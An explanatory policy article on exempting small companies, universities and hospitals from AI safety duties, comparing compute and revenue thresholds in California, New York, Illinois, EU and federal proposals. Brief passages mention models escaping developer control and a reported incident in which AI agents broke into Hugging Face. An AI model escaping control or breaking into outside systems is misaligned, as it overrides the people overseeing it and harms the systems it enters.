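# Exempting universities, small companies and hospitals from AI safety obligations below a danger threshold

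## What is an exemption below a danger threshold?

AI safety laws may require organisations that build or run AI systems to test them for dangerous behaviour, record how they handle risk, or report accidents to a public authority. An exemption frees a class of organisations, activities or systems from such a duty. Lawmakers usually write exemptions with universities, small companies and hospitals in mind. An exemption below a danger threshold applies only while the risk stays below a certain level, the threshold. Above it, the duty applies to everyone. A university that trained a model able to guide someone through making a biological weapon would therefore have the same duty as a technology company.

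### Two families of duties

AI laws guard against two very different dangers. One is catastrophe caused by very capable models. The other is harm to individuals, such as patients, job applicants or borrowers, when someone uses an AI system on them.

In the United States, most rules meant to prevent AI catastrophes are so far state laws. California's governor signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), by the law firm Goodwin, called it the first law of its kind in the country. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Wiley Rein, New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and its final version on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. Illinois followed on July 6, 2026, with its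 Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. That act also takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the National Law Review notes that many of its duties begin only in 2028.

These statutes concern frontier models, meaning general-purpose models whose training took more than a stated amount of computation. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. A risk from information that anyone could find elsewhere in much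 the same form does not count.

The largest developers must publish a safety framework describing how they check a model for catastrophic capabilities, what they do if they find any, and how they protect the model from theft. Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois. Illinois also requires a yearly independent audit of the largest developers.

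Rules against harm to individuals depend first on what a system is for. The main example is the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (June 13, 2024), which EU lawmakers amended through the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (July 8, 2026). The Act applies strict duties to AI systems it classes as high-risk because of their use or product type, however little computation went into them. Their developers must manage each system's risks throughout its life, design it so that a human can oversee it, and keep technical documentation that an inspector can check.

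*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) describes a similar American proposal, Texas House Bill 1709, which the state's legislature considered until mid-March 2025. The bill would have required risk management plans and impact assessments for any AI system whose decisions could materially affect a consumer's access to services such as banking and health care, or to opportunities such as employment. Ball and Ramakrishnan found the same basic framework in proposals from at least a dozen states.

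The two families use different scales of harm. Under the EU definitions, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, the death of one person or serious harm to one person's health is a "serious incident". California's definition of catastrophic risk starts at more than 50 casualties, though developers there must also report some smaller incidents, such as a loss of control that injures somebody.

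The EU Act contains both kinds of rule. Its drafters began with systems and their uses and added general-purpose models later, as generative AI spread, according to the commentary in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*. The most capable of these models carry what the Act calls "systemic risk", and their makers have additional duties. The Act can therefore apply to one organisation because its model is powerful and to another because of how it uses a weak one.

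### Who builds, who uses

The US frontier laws bind the developer, the organisation that trains a model. EU law distinguishes between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system or model, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system in its professional work. Under the European Commission's text, "putting into service" means supplying a system for first use, including the supplier's own use. A hospital that builds a tool for its own wards can therefore be both provider and deployer, even if it never sells the tool.

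Few universities or hospitals train a large model from scratch, since there are cheaper ways to get one. They can download an open-weight model, whose trained parameters (the internal numbers that determine its output) are available to anyone, and run it on their own machines. They can fine-tune an existing model, which means training it further on a smaller set of data, such as a hospital's discharge letters. They can also use distillation, which means training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. Any of these methods can give a small organisation a model far more capable than it could have afforded to build, so an organisation's size becomes a less reliable guide to the power of the models it holds.

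### Thresholds, proxies and tiers

Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) wrote the fullest official treatment of thresholds in this field, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, at the request of California's governor. They define a threshold as a simple decision rule that compares a quantity with a fixed value and gives more scrutiny to whoever exceeds that value. They concede that any such rule is weak because it sets a sharp cutoff when most risks rise gradually, and because the cutoff must use something measurable even when the risk itself can't be fully measured.

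Hence the need for a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for danger in a legal text. Bommasani and colleagues sort the candidates by what they describe:

- the developer, for example its revenue or number of employees;
- the cost of building the model, including the computation it took;
- the model itself, for example its score on a test of finding software vulnerabilities;
- the model's impact, for example how many people use it.

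Older fields of regulation use all of these. American employers with at most ten workers need not keep certain injury logs, which is a test of the organisation. The limit of 100 parts per million of lead in the accessible parts of children's products is a test of the product, since a toy with more lead is just as dangerous when a small workshop makes it. The lead limit is close to a danger threshold in the strict sense, because the quantity it restricts is nearly the same as the hazard. AI has no equivalent of lead content yet. Statutory thresholds for computation or revenue are proxies, so a model can be dangerous below them or harmless above them.

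Lawmakers can also use tiering, which gives smaller or safer actors lighter duties instead of none. SB 53 does this. Every developer of a frontier model must report critical safety incidents and publish a short transparency report covering, for example, the model's release date, intended uses and restrictions on use. Only a large frontier developer, one that also passes a revenue test together with its affiliates, must write and publish a safety framework. An analysis of the bill for the California State Assembly described what the smaller developers owe as a "high-level transparency report". A start-up that is above the computation limit but doesn't meet the revenue test is therefore exempt from some duties and bound by others.

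### How to estimate training compute

The proxy in most frontier laws is training compute: the total number of arithmetic operations that went into training a model, counted in FLOP (one FLOP is one operation). During training, a language model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, then about four more to work out how each parameter should change. This gives a rule of thumb:

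training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) include the formula in an annex, for models in which every parameter takes part in processing every token. The European Commission applies it to a language model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens:

6 × (3.8 × 10^9) × (3.3 × 10^12) ≈ 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP

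California and New York set their limit at 10^26, about 1,300 times higher. A developer would need to train a model with about a trillion parameters on about 17 trillion tokens to cross it.

Many newer models are sparse, meaning that they use only a fraction of their parameters on each token, and the formula should count only those active parameters. Trinity Large, an open-weight model from Arcee AI and its partners, has 400 billion parameters but uses 13 billion of them per token, and its developers trained it on 17 trillion tokens, according to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026). With 13 billion parameters, the formula gives about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP for this main stage of training, roughly an eighth of the 10^25 at which the EU Act presumes systemic risk. Using all 400 billion would give about 4.1 × 10^25 and wrongly place the model above that threshold.

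Developers who know their hardware better than their model's architecture can instead estimate compute by multiplying the number of chips by the running time, the chips' peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. The Commission accepts either method if the provider believes the estimate is accurate to within 30 percent.

### Organisation, activity or system

A legislature can exempt an organisation, an activity or a system. People don't distinguish between these in everyday talk about "exempting universities".

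An exemption for an organisation depends on the model owner's status, regardless of what the owner has built. The Texas bill would have exempted corporations that the federal Small Business Administration counts as small, and a rule exempting accredited universities would work the same way.

An exemption for an activity depends on what people are doing. The EU definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, so a company laboratory can benefit as much as a university department.

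An exemption for a system depends on the properties of the model, and the standard example is a compute limit. Such an exemption can help small organisations without mentioning them. *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that the most compute-intensive models cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars to train, so a limit at that level automatically exempts smaller developers.

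Suppose a university trains a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP and then publishes the weights. A university exemption covers it before and after publication, an EU-style research exemption covers it only until publication, and an exemption for models below 10^26 FLOP doesn't cover it at all. Now suppose a bank fine-tunes a small model to sort invoices. The university exemption doesn't cover the bank, the research exemption ends once the model sorts real invoices, and the compute limit exempts the bank throughout. Of the three, only the compute limit matches the danger of catastrophe in both cases, and only to the extent that compute is a good measure of that danger.

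### Where the disagreement lies

Two facts matter about any case: whether the actor is large or small, and whether the system is dangerous or harmless.

| | Dangerous system | Harmless system |
|---|---|---|
| **Large actor** | Agreed: duties apply. *A leading AI company with a model that could help build a weapon* | Disputed: is size a reason for duties? *A supermarket chain that trains a modest model to forecast demand* |
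| **Small actor** | Disputed: is smallness a reason for relief? *A start-up with a model as capable as the leaders'* | Agreed: little or no duty. *A university class that trains a toy model* |

People broadly agree that the law should cover large actors with dangerous systems. The Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* observes that industry and government have mostly accepted that the law should single out the most advanced systems. They still disagree about what duties to attach. There is little dispute about exempting small actors with harmless systems, and California's legislators wrote in SB 53 that they wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier".

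A small actor with a dangerous system is a harder case. Bommasani and colleagues warn that many small entities can develop influential and potentially risky models, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek. Even Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, they add, may look small by conventional measures such as headcount. Ball and Ramakrishnan would still base frontier regulation on the size of a developer's effort, for instance by covering developers that spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A high threshold would spare start-ups and let regulators focus their scarce expertise on the few firms at the frontier. California's legislators chose relief for smaller companies for now, but wrote in the same statute that these companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that further legislation may then be needed.

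Accepting a danger threshold as defined above settles this case in principle, because a dangerous system is above the threshold and its developer's small size no longer matters. People can still disagree about the practical questions of whether a regulator can recognise the dangerous system in time and how many harmless ones it will burden in the attempt.

Large organizations with harmless AI systems attract less sympathy, but lawmakers still have to decide whether to exempt them. Bommasani and colleagues warn that tests of company size can cover huge firms in other industries that are only experimenting with AI. Rules based on how AI is used can also cover too much. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that the Texas bill might have required an impact assessment from an employer who advertised a job on social media, because the platform's algorithm decides who sees the ad. They do see a case for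 regulating everything the largest AI developers do, including their work on weak models, because a firm may let a foreign government steal a powerful algorithm or fail to notice a saboteur on its staff, and neither failure is tied to a particular model. That argument is persuasive for frontier AI companies, but it gives no reason to regulate a supermarket. Their test would exclude a supermarket too, because it counts spending on advanced AI research and ignores turnover.

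The table has to be filled in once for each of the two dangers, because the same system can fall in different columns. A hospital might use a model trained with as much compute as the Commission's example (7.5 × 10^22 FLOP) to flag patients who may be developing sepsis. The model poses no catastrophic danger, and no frontier law covers it. But if it misses a patient who then dies, it has done exactly the kind of harm that use-based rules exist to prevent, however little compute was used to train it.

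## Why exempt anyone?

The main economic reason for exempting small organisations is that much of the cost of complying with a rule is the same for organisations of any size. A company has to write a risk management plan, pay someone who understands the law and hire an auditor whether its system has a thousand users or ten million. But the harm the rule prevents often grows with the number of users, so a rule that is worth its cost for a large company may not be for a small one that sells the same product.

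### The break-even size

Suppose that compliance costs an organisation a fixed amount F each year, plus an amount c for each unit of activity, such as each user. Suppose also that compliance prevents harm worth b per unit. For an organisation with q units of activity, the rule prevents harm worth b × q and costs F + c × q. Regulating that organisation pays only if

q > F / (b − c)

To illustrate with invented numbers, let F be $1 million, b $3 and c $1. Each user then brings a net benefit of $2, so 500,000 users would cover the fixed cost. The rule would prevent $600,000 of harm at a cost of $1.2 million for a company with 200,000 users, and $6 million of harm at a cost of $3 million for one with 2 million.

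The formula only works if b, the harm the duty prevents per user, is larger than c, its cost per user. Otherwise the duty isn't worth imposing on anyone, and exempting small firms doesn't fix it.

The break-even size falls quickly as compliance prevents more harm per person. If compliance for a hospital's diagnostic tool prevented $101 of harm per patient, at the same costs as before, the break-even size would be 10,000 patients a year. A small hospital could then be above its break-even size while an online game with 400,000 players was below its own.

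William Brock and David Evans studied lighter duties for small firms in *The Economics of Regulatory Tiering* (1985), a few years after Congress told federal agencies to consider them. They found that such tiering can be justified where compliance or administration has economies of scale. The regulator's costs count in the same way as F. If supervising each company cost the government $200,000 a year, the break-even size in the example would rise from 500,000 to 600,000 users.

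Tiering also raises the size at which the full duty is worth imposing. Suppose a lighter version of the rule costs $100,000 plus 50 cents per user and prevents $2 of harm per user. Its benefits exceed its costs above about 67,000 users. The full rule prevents more harm, but its extra benefit over the light one is only 50 cents per user after running costs, and its fixed cost is $900,000 higher. It becomes the better choice only above 1.8 million users, more than three times the 500,000 at which it would be worthwhile if there were no light rule.

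### How firms react to an exemption

The calculation so far has taken each organisation's size as given, but firms choose how much to produce, and an exemption affects that choice. Louis Kaplow's *Optimal Regulation with Exemptions* (2019) models firms that decide whether to enter the market and how much to sell. The firms differ in productivity, which the regulator can't observe.

Some firms shrink to escape the rule. With a limit of 500,000 users and the costs above, a firm with 510,000 users could avoid $1.51 million a year in compliance costs by turning away 10,000 of them. Exempt firms produce too much because they pay neither for precautions nor for the harm their products do to others. They can therefore undercut regulated competitors, and new small firms have an extra reason to enter the market. Kaplow points out that exempt firms may cause a disproportionate share of the harm, partly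 because the exemption moves harmful activity to them.

More surprisingly, he finds that the incentive to shrink can be too weak as well as too strong, because regulated firms still do some harm. Suppose an unregulated product does $5 of harm per user and a regulated one does $2. If a firm shrinks from 1 million regulated users to 500,000 unregulated ones, total harm rises from $2 million to $2.5 million. If it starts with 2 million regulated users instead, total harm falls from $4 million to $2.5 million, as long as the users it loses don't move to another unregulated product.

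Higher compliance costs also don't always justify a higher exemption in Kaplow's model. When a duty costs more, more firms shrink to the limit to avoid it, and raising the limit would then let all of them expand without safeguards. A lawmaker who set an exemption using only the break-even formula would miss these effects.

### When one failure is a catastrophe

The formula suits harm to individuals fairly well, because it happens to one patient or job applicant at a time. But the formula is based on the premise that harm grows with size, which may not be true of catastrophes.

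Suppose that one failure of a model would cost society $1 billion, whoever built it. A duty that costs $1 million a year then pays for itself if it cuts the yearly chance of failure by 0.1 percentage points, because 0.001 × $1 billion = $1 million. These figures are again only illustrative, but the result doesn't depend on the number of users, so it is the same for a start-up with ten employees as for a company with a billion customers. If compliance also costs something per user, the start-up is cheaper to make safe.

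Size may still affect the probability, because a model with more users gives more people the chance to misuse it. But one determined user can be enough, and someone who steals a model or downloads an open-weight one doesn't need to be a customer.

However, a duty can only reduce a risk that exists. If the chance that a university's model causes a billion-dollar disaster is one in a million per year, even a perfect safeguard would prevent only $1,000 of expected harm a year. Most small organisations are probably in this position. The harmlessness of their models is a good reason to exempt them, but it no longer applies if they acquire a dangerous one.

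Regulators also can't always tell in advance which models are dangerous. If a rule costs 100 developers $1 million each and only one has a dangerous model, the rule has to cut that developer's yearly chance of failure by 10 percentage points to be worthwhile. A more accurate proxy for danger would lower the required reduction in risk by exempting harmless developers.

Lawsuits deter small firms less than large ones. A company with $10 million in assets can lose at most $10 million, even if it causes $1 billion in damage, so its owners have less reason to pay for prevention. For catastrophic risks, this weighs against exempting small developers from safety obligations and relying on lawsuits instead.

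### What compliance with AI rules costs

The case for any particular exemption depends on F. There is little evidence on F for AI rules, and most of it concerns the EU AI Act.

Andrea Renda and colleagues wrote *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence in Europe* (2021) for the European Commission before the Act existed. They forecast that a company with no quality management system (documented procedures for checking its own work) would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up and about €71,400 a year to maintain it. With the setup cost spread over five years, the total is roughly €110,000 to €137,000 a year. At a net benefit of €2 per user, as in the example above, the break-even size would be about 55,000 to 69,000 users. The forecast covers only one of the Act's duties, and companies that already have such a system, as many makers of medical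 devices do, would pay less.

More recent work describes the burden but doesn't estimate its cost. *Simplifying European AI Regulation* (Hacker, Kilian and Costas, 2025), written for the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, draws on anonymous interviews. The German AI Association (2026), which represents AI companies, quotes two of the interviews in its comments on the Digital Omnibus. A mid-sized industrial AI company spoke of "enormous resources in personnel and external consultancy" that brought no real value for its product. A small legal technology company counted about a thousand pages of relevant regulatory material, more than it could study systematically.

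The German AI Association calls these cases representative, but a handful of anonymous interviews can't establish that. The interviews do support the assumption that part of the cost is fixed, since a company of ten people needs as long to read a thousand pages as a company of ten thousand, but a lawmaker can't determine from them whether F is €50,000 or €5 million.

The association also cites the Commission's projection that simplification will save businesses up to €1 billion a year in administrative costs, or about €5 billion by 2029. That figure covers a wider package that also revises rules on data and cybersecurity, so the AI Act's share must be smaller. It is also a forecast by the body that proposed the reform, and a total for the whole economy doesn't show how costs differ between small and large firms.

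There is only indirect evidence of how burdensome the American frontier laws are. Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* argues that the Illinois act isn't particularly burdensome, because it covers only the largest developers and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. The endorsements suggest that those two companies can afford to comply. But they are weak evidence about a start-up's costs, and a critic could read them as a sign that large companies welcome rules that smaller rivals would struggle to follow.

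### Do safety rules entrench large firms?

Fixed costs are hardest on firms with few customers to spread them over. If complying with a rule costs $1 million, that is $10 per user for a firm with 100,000 users and one cent per user for a firm with 100 million. Critics of AI regulation conclude that safety rules protect large firms from competition. Some also accuse those firms of regulatory capture, which means shaping regulation for their own benefit.

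A fixed compliance cost adds proportionally more to the cost of a small training run than a large one, as a rough calculation shows. Assume that chips can perform 10^15 operations per second, achieve 40 percent of this speed in training and rent for $2 an hour. Training a model with 10^25 FLOP then takes about 7 million chip-hours and costs about $14 million, while training one with 10^27 FLOP costs about $1.4 billion. A safety obligation that costs $1 million to meet would add about 7 percent to the cost of the smaller run and less than 0.1 percent to the cost of the larger.

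Privacy law provides some evidence that covering everyone can hurt small companies. In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg studied websites' use of outside technology vendors before and after the EU's General Data Protection Regulation took effect in 2018. Websites cut their use of vendors by 15 percent in the short run and were more likely to drop small ones, so the vendor market became 17 percent more concentrated. The regulation binds small firms too, with few exceptions, so the study can't show that a rule exempting them would have the same effect.

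With an exemption, the fixed cost falls only on large firms, which gives small ones an advantage. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark used this point in October 2025 to argue that simple rules with thresholds that protect start-ups could benefit "the entire ecosystem", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

His reply is sound for a firm that stays small, but less so for one that grows. The German AI Association describes a "cliff effect" in the EU Act as originally written, under which a company lost its lighter treatment as soon as it exceeded the limit for small and medium-sized enterprises, even slightly. A single funding round or rapid hiring could push a company over the limit before its compliance staff were in place. A limit can therefore protect newcomers while discouraging them from growing into serious rivals.

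Safety obligations can also cause delay. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former AI adviser to President Trump, warned in August 2026 that mandatory testing would create a "DMV for AI" (the DMV is the American office that issues driving licences), with long queues of models waiting for approval. Such a queue would hurt a start-up with a few months of cash left more than a rich laboratory. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) replied that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite heavy regulation, which shows that regulation and competition can coexist. But the city might have had even more restaurants without the rules, and opening a restaurant doesn't require $14 million of computing.

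### The dispute over Anthropic's draft bill

These arguments came up in a dispute over federal legislation. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory outside testing of models above a compute threshold. He conceded that regulation is often "both ineffective and burdensome" because regulators lack information, and that detailed rules in 2023 and 2024 would have risked creating pointless work. But he argued that the dangers had since become clear enough to justify binding rules.

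Anthropic then turned its proposals into a draft bill and gave it to members of Congress. Politico published the draft on October 16. The draft counts a model as frontier from 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of California's threshold, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). Sacks wrote that some of the ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

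Sacks returned to the subject on November 30, when Amodei published another essay asking for federal legislation. Sacks argued that the proposed limit of 10^25 FLOP would impose costs on smaller developers that better-funded laboratories could absorb more easily, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). The article puts the leading models at about 10^27 FLOP, 100 times the limit.

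If that estimate is right, the limit is indeed far below the frontier. Models between 10^25 and 10^27 FLOP used less compute than the leading models, but they could still be harmful. Anthropic had the opposite concern when it endorsed California's law. It accepted 10^26 FLOP as a starting point but warned that some powerful models might fall outside it.

The claim about start-ups depends on who would owe duties under the bill, which a compute limit only partly determines. According to the law firm Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), Anthropic's June framework covered only developers of very large models whose yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose yearly AI research budget exceeds $1 billion. If the bill keeps that test, a start-up that spends $14 million on a training run and earns $20 million a year would have no duties under it. Sacks's prediction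 may still come true because he says "eventually", and a revenue limit fixed in dollars will catch more start-ups as they grow. But EconoTimes reports no figures from him on how many firms the bill would cover or what they would pay.

Anthropic's most direct answer to the start-up argument is still the one Clark gave in 2025, that thresholds protect small firms. Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, published a long defence of the draft in October 2026. The four criticisms he set out to answer, as quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, don't include the burden on start-ups. They concern state law, the power to block models, the level of risk that triggers that power, and the lessons of the summer's AI incidents.

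Sacks also accused Anthropic in 2025 of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", The Decoder reported. In July 2026 he said that it was lobbying to hamstring Chinese makers of open-weight models, who threaten its business. *Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejects open model ban but calls for testing* (Shepard and Eastland) reports that Amodei denied this and said Anthropic had never advocated a ban on such models, though he wants mandatory tests for both open and closed models. In a September post, which Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) reproduces, Sacks called Anthropic and OpenAI a duopoly. He told them to slow down by themselves if they were worried, instead of asking for evaluators to "police competitors who aren't even at the frontier". He argued that the prospect of lawsuits and the demands of customers already gave them good reason to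 be careful.

The evidence on motives is mixed. Anthropic spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, according to Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026), but companies can lobby out of sincere concern as well as self-interest. Some of Anthropic's requests would slow its own work. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that in the November essay, Amodei asked Congress to make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using their latest models to train new ones, and said that Anthropic had postponed training its next model by at least six weeks. But the waiting period Anthropic plans to try voluntarily is only 14 days, according to the Greek outlet InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Sacks isn't neutral either, since venture capitalists make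 their money from start-ups. Still, a rule can be worthwhile even if a company supports it for selfish reasons.

Safety advocates attacked the same draft as too weak. They compared it with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July. That bill scales its audits and assessments to a company's revenue and resources, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Shakeel Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, objects that the Anthropic draft sets no standards for outside evaluators and lets them certify themselves. The draft also let laboratories pay their evaluators, as long as the payment didn't depend on the result, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

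Hashim quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who expects auditors to compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". In the break-even formula, such competition would lower F for small developers, but it would also lower b, the harm prevented, and an audit that finds nothing isn't worth even a low price. Anyone can confirm from the draft's text that the standards are missing, whereas Bullock's expectation about the auditors is a forecast. It is plausible where the company under review picks and pays the reviewer.

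The advocates' other main complaint is about how the draft handles blocking dangerous models. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to block one, and the court would owe no deference to the department or the evaluators. The court would also have to consider the harm that a ban would do to the developer, users and the public. According to Hashim, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft doesn't tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

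A court could act only against a foreseeable and imminent risk from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control, and only if the risk exceeded California's limits for damage or casualties. Mother Jones notes that the government could therefore do nothing about a model that seemed likely to kill only a few people.

Zvi Mowshowitz adds that the July attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face would have triggered nothing under such high limits. That seems right for the power to block a model but too strong for the draft as a whole, which Cimino says would require developers to report when a model breaks containment and gains access to outside systems. Cimino also says it is "probably time to re-evaluate" the limits. Stanciuc reports that Anthropic has promised to revise the draft's wording on state laws, and InfoCom reports that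 Amodei asked in November for a federal minimum that states could exceed.

Sacks and the safety advocates disagree less about exemptions than their heated dispute suggests. He objects that the draft would cover too many developers, while they object that it would demand too little of those it covers. Congress could meet both objections by imposing stricter duties on fewer companies. However, this would exempt any small developer whose model turned out to be capable of a billion-dollar failure.

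## Which small companies do current laws exempt?

The American frontier laws and bills sort developers in two steps. First, a compute limit excludes developers whose models were trained with less than a stated amount of compute. Then a test of revenue, spending or both determines which of the remaining developers have the full set of duties. A company above the compute limit but too small to meet the second test usually still has some duties, so most "small company exemptions" in these laws remove only the expensive ones.

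### The state laws use revenue alone

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define frontier developers in nearly the same way. A company becomes a frontier developer when it trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, and a large frontier developer if its gross revenue also exceeds $500 million a year. The revenue of its affiliates (companies that control it, that it controls, or that have the same owner) counts too. New York adopted these thresholds in its March 2026 amendment, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* describes them as the same as California's. New York has a separate clause for university research.

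The revenue can come from any business, so a retailer with $600 million in sales would be a large frontier developer if it trained one frontier model. A laboratory with no customers would not be one, even if its model were better than the retailer's.

A frontier developer with $499 million in revenue still has to publish transparency reports and report critical safety incidents in all three states. California also prohibits it from making materially false statements about catastrophic risk or preventing its employees from reporting a catastrophic danger to the authorities. If an incident puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must alert the authorities within 24 hours.

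None of this requires the smaller developer to test its model for dangerous capabilities. In California, only large developers must summarize their catastrophic risk assessments in their transparency reports, and National Law Review describes the same division in Illinois. Large developers' other duties are also the expensive ones. In New York, they must write a safety framework, send the state quarterly summaries of any assessments of the risks from using their models internally, and, if privately held, name everyone who owns 5 percent or more of the company.

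The smaller developers' duties may also be hard to enforce. In New York, all the violations that Wiley Rein's lawyers list are failures by large frontier developers. The first can cost such a developer as much as $1 million, and a later one as much as $3 million. California's legislators also wrote their penalty clause for large frontier developers. A smaller company that didn't report a critical incident would be breaking the law, but the state might be unable to fine it under these acts.

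The state laws, SB 53 and the RAISE Act, apply to companies that train models, not to their customers. A small firm that builds a product on another company's frontier model therefore has no duties under either law, however dangerous the model is. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, contrasts these laws with California's failed Senate Bill 1047, which would also have placed obligations on auditors and on companies that supply computing power.

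The Illinois act's requirement for annual disclosure statements and its ban on false statements take effect on January 1, 2027. Its requirements for transparency reports, incident reports, safety frameworks and audits take effect a year later.

### The FRONTIER Act requires both revenue and spending

The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, keeps the limit of 10^26 operations but tests spending as well as revenue. A developer is large only if it and its affiliates had more than $50 million in gross revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous 36 months. Those thresholds average about $17 million in revenue and $333 million in spending a year. A "very large" developer needs more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending over the same period.

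The duties grow with each tier:

- Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report for each new model, report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and make no knowingly inaccurate statements in its transparency reports.
- A large frontier developer must also follow a published safety framework, hire an outside auditor every year to check that it does, and register with the Commerce Department.
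- A very large frontier developer must also retain an assessor licensed by the government, who judges whether the safety measures are good enough and reports at least every six months.

An auditor checks whether a company kept its own promises, which may have been modest. The licensed assessor must decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable given the model's benefits, and only the top tier has to undergo this second kind of review.

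The FRONTIER Act would still be stricter than the state laws on developers below the first money test. They could face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, with each day counted as a separate violation. They would also have to report more incidents. New York counts a theft of model weights or a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, but the federal bill would count either event even if nobody was hurt.

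The FRONTIER Act grew out of a June 2026 discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, which may have offered small developers more relief. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, that draft had a revenue threshold for frontier developers in general. A start-up below such a threshold would have been exempt from even the basic duties, whatever its model could do. The FRONTIER Act has no revenue test for those duties.

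Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, relay a Politico report that Trahan is rewriting the bill and may go ahead without Obernolte, who hasn't agreed to the changes. Her version would override only less strict state laws, and would add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help to build their successors. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, which may help her. But bills that haven't passed lapse when the new Congress convenes in January 2027, so she would have to reintroduce hers.

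### Anthropic's framework requires either one

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (June 2026) covers developers above a compute limit of 10^25 operations if they have more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Anthropic's earlier transparency proposal also used an either-or test, with a revenue limit of about $100 million, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic proposes new transparency framework for frontier AI models*.

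The framework has only one tier of obligations. A covered developer would have to publish a risk report every six months, hire an independent evaluator, run a security programme and report critical incidents within 15 days. A developer that meets neither financial test would have none of these obligations, even if its model were the most capable in the world. At present, a developer could hardly build such a model for less than $1 billion a year, but that may change as training becomes cheaper.

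The bill that Anthropic drafted afterwards probably has the same test, but published accounts of the leaked draft leave this unclear. They give its compute limit, 10^25, but don't settle the money test. An Anthropic spokesperson told Reuters that the bill represents the framework's proposals, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act in New York's Assembly, also thought that the two closely matched, in a comment that Mowshowitz reproduces in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*. But Bores also complained that the bill was weaker in places, and Baker Botts attributes the either-or test only to the framework. If the bill uses compute alone, Sacks's warning about start-ups becomes much stronger.

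No member of Congress appears to have introduced the draft. On November 30 Amodei outlined a broader law that would include risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model or uses it internally. According to Common Dreams, Charlie Bullock replied that Anthropic's lobbyists had so far promoted only the October draft, which lacked these provisions.

The table compares the tests. "Full duties" means everything the text requires of its main group of developers.

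| Law or proposal | Compute limit | Money test for full duties | What a developer below the money test owes | Status on December 1, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Over $500 million revenue a year, with affiliates | Transparency and incident reports; no false statements | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | Same as California | Transparency and incident reports | Begins January 1, 2027 |
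| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 | Same as California | Transparency and incident reports | Begins in stages, 2027 and 2028 |
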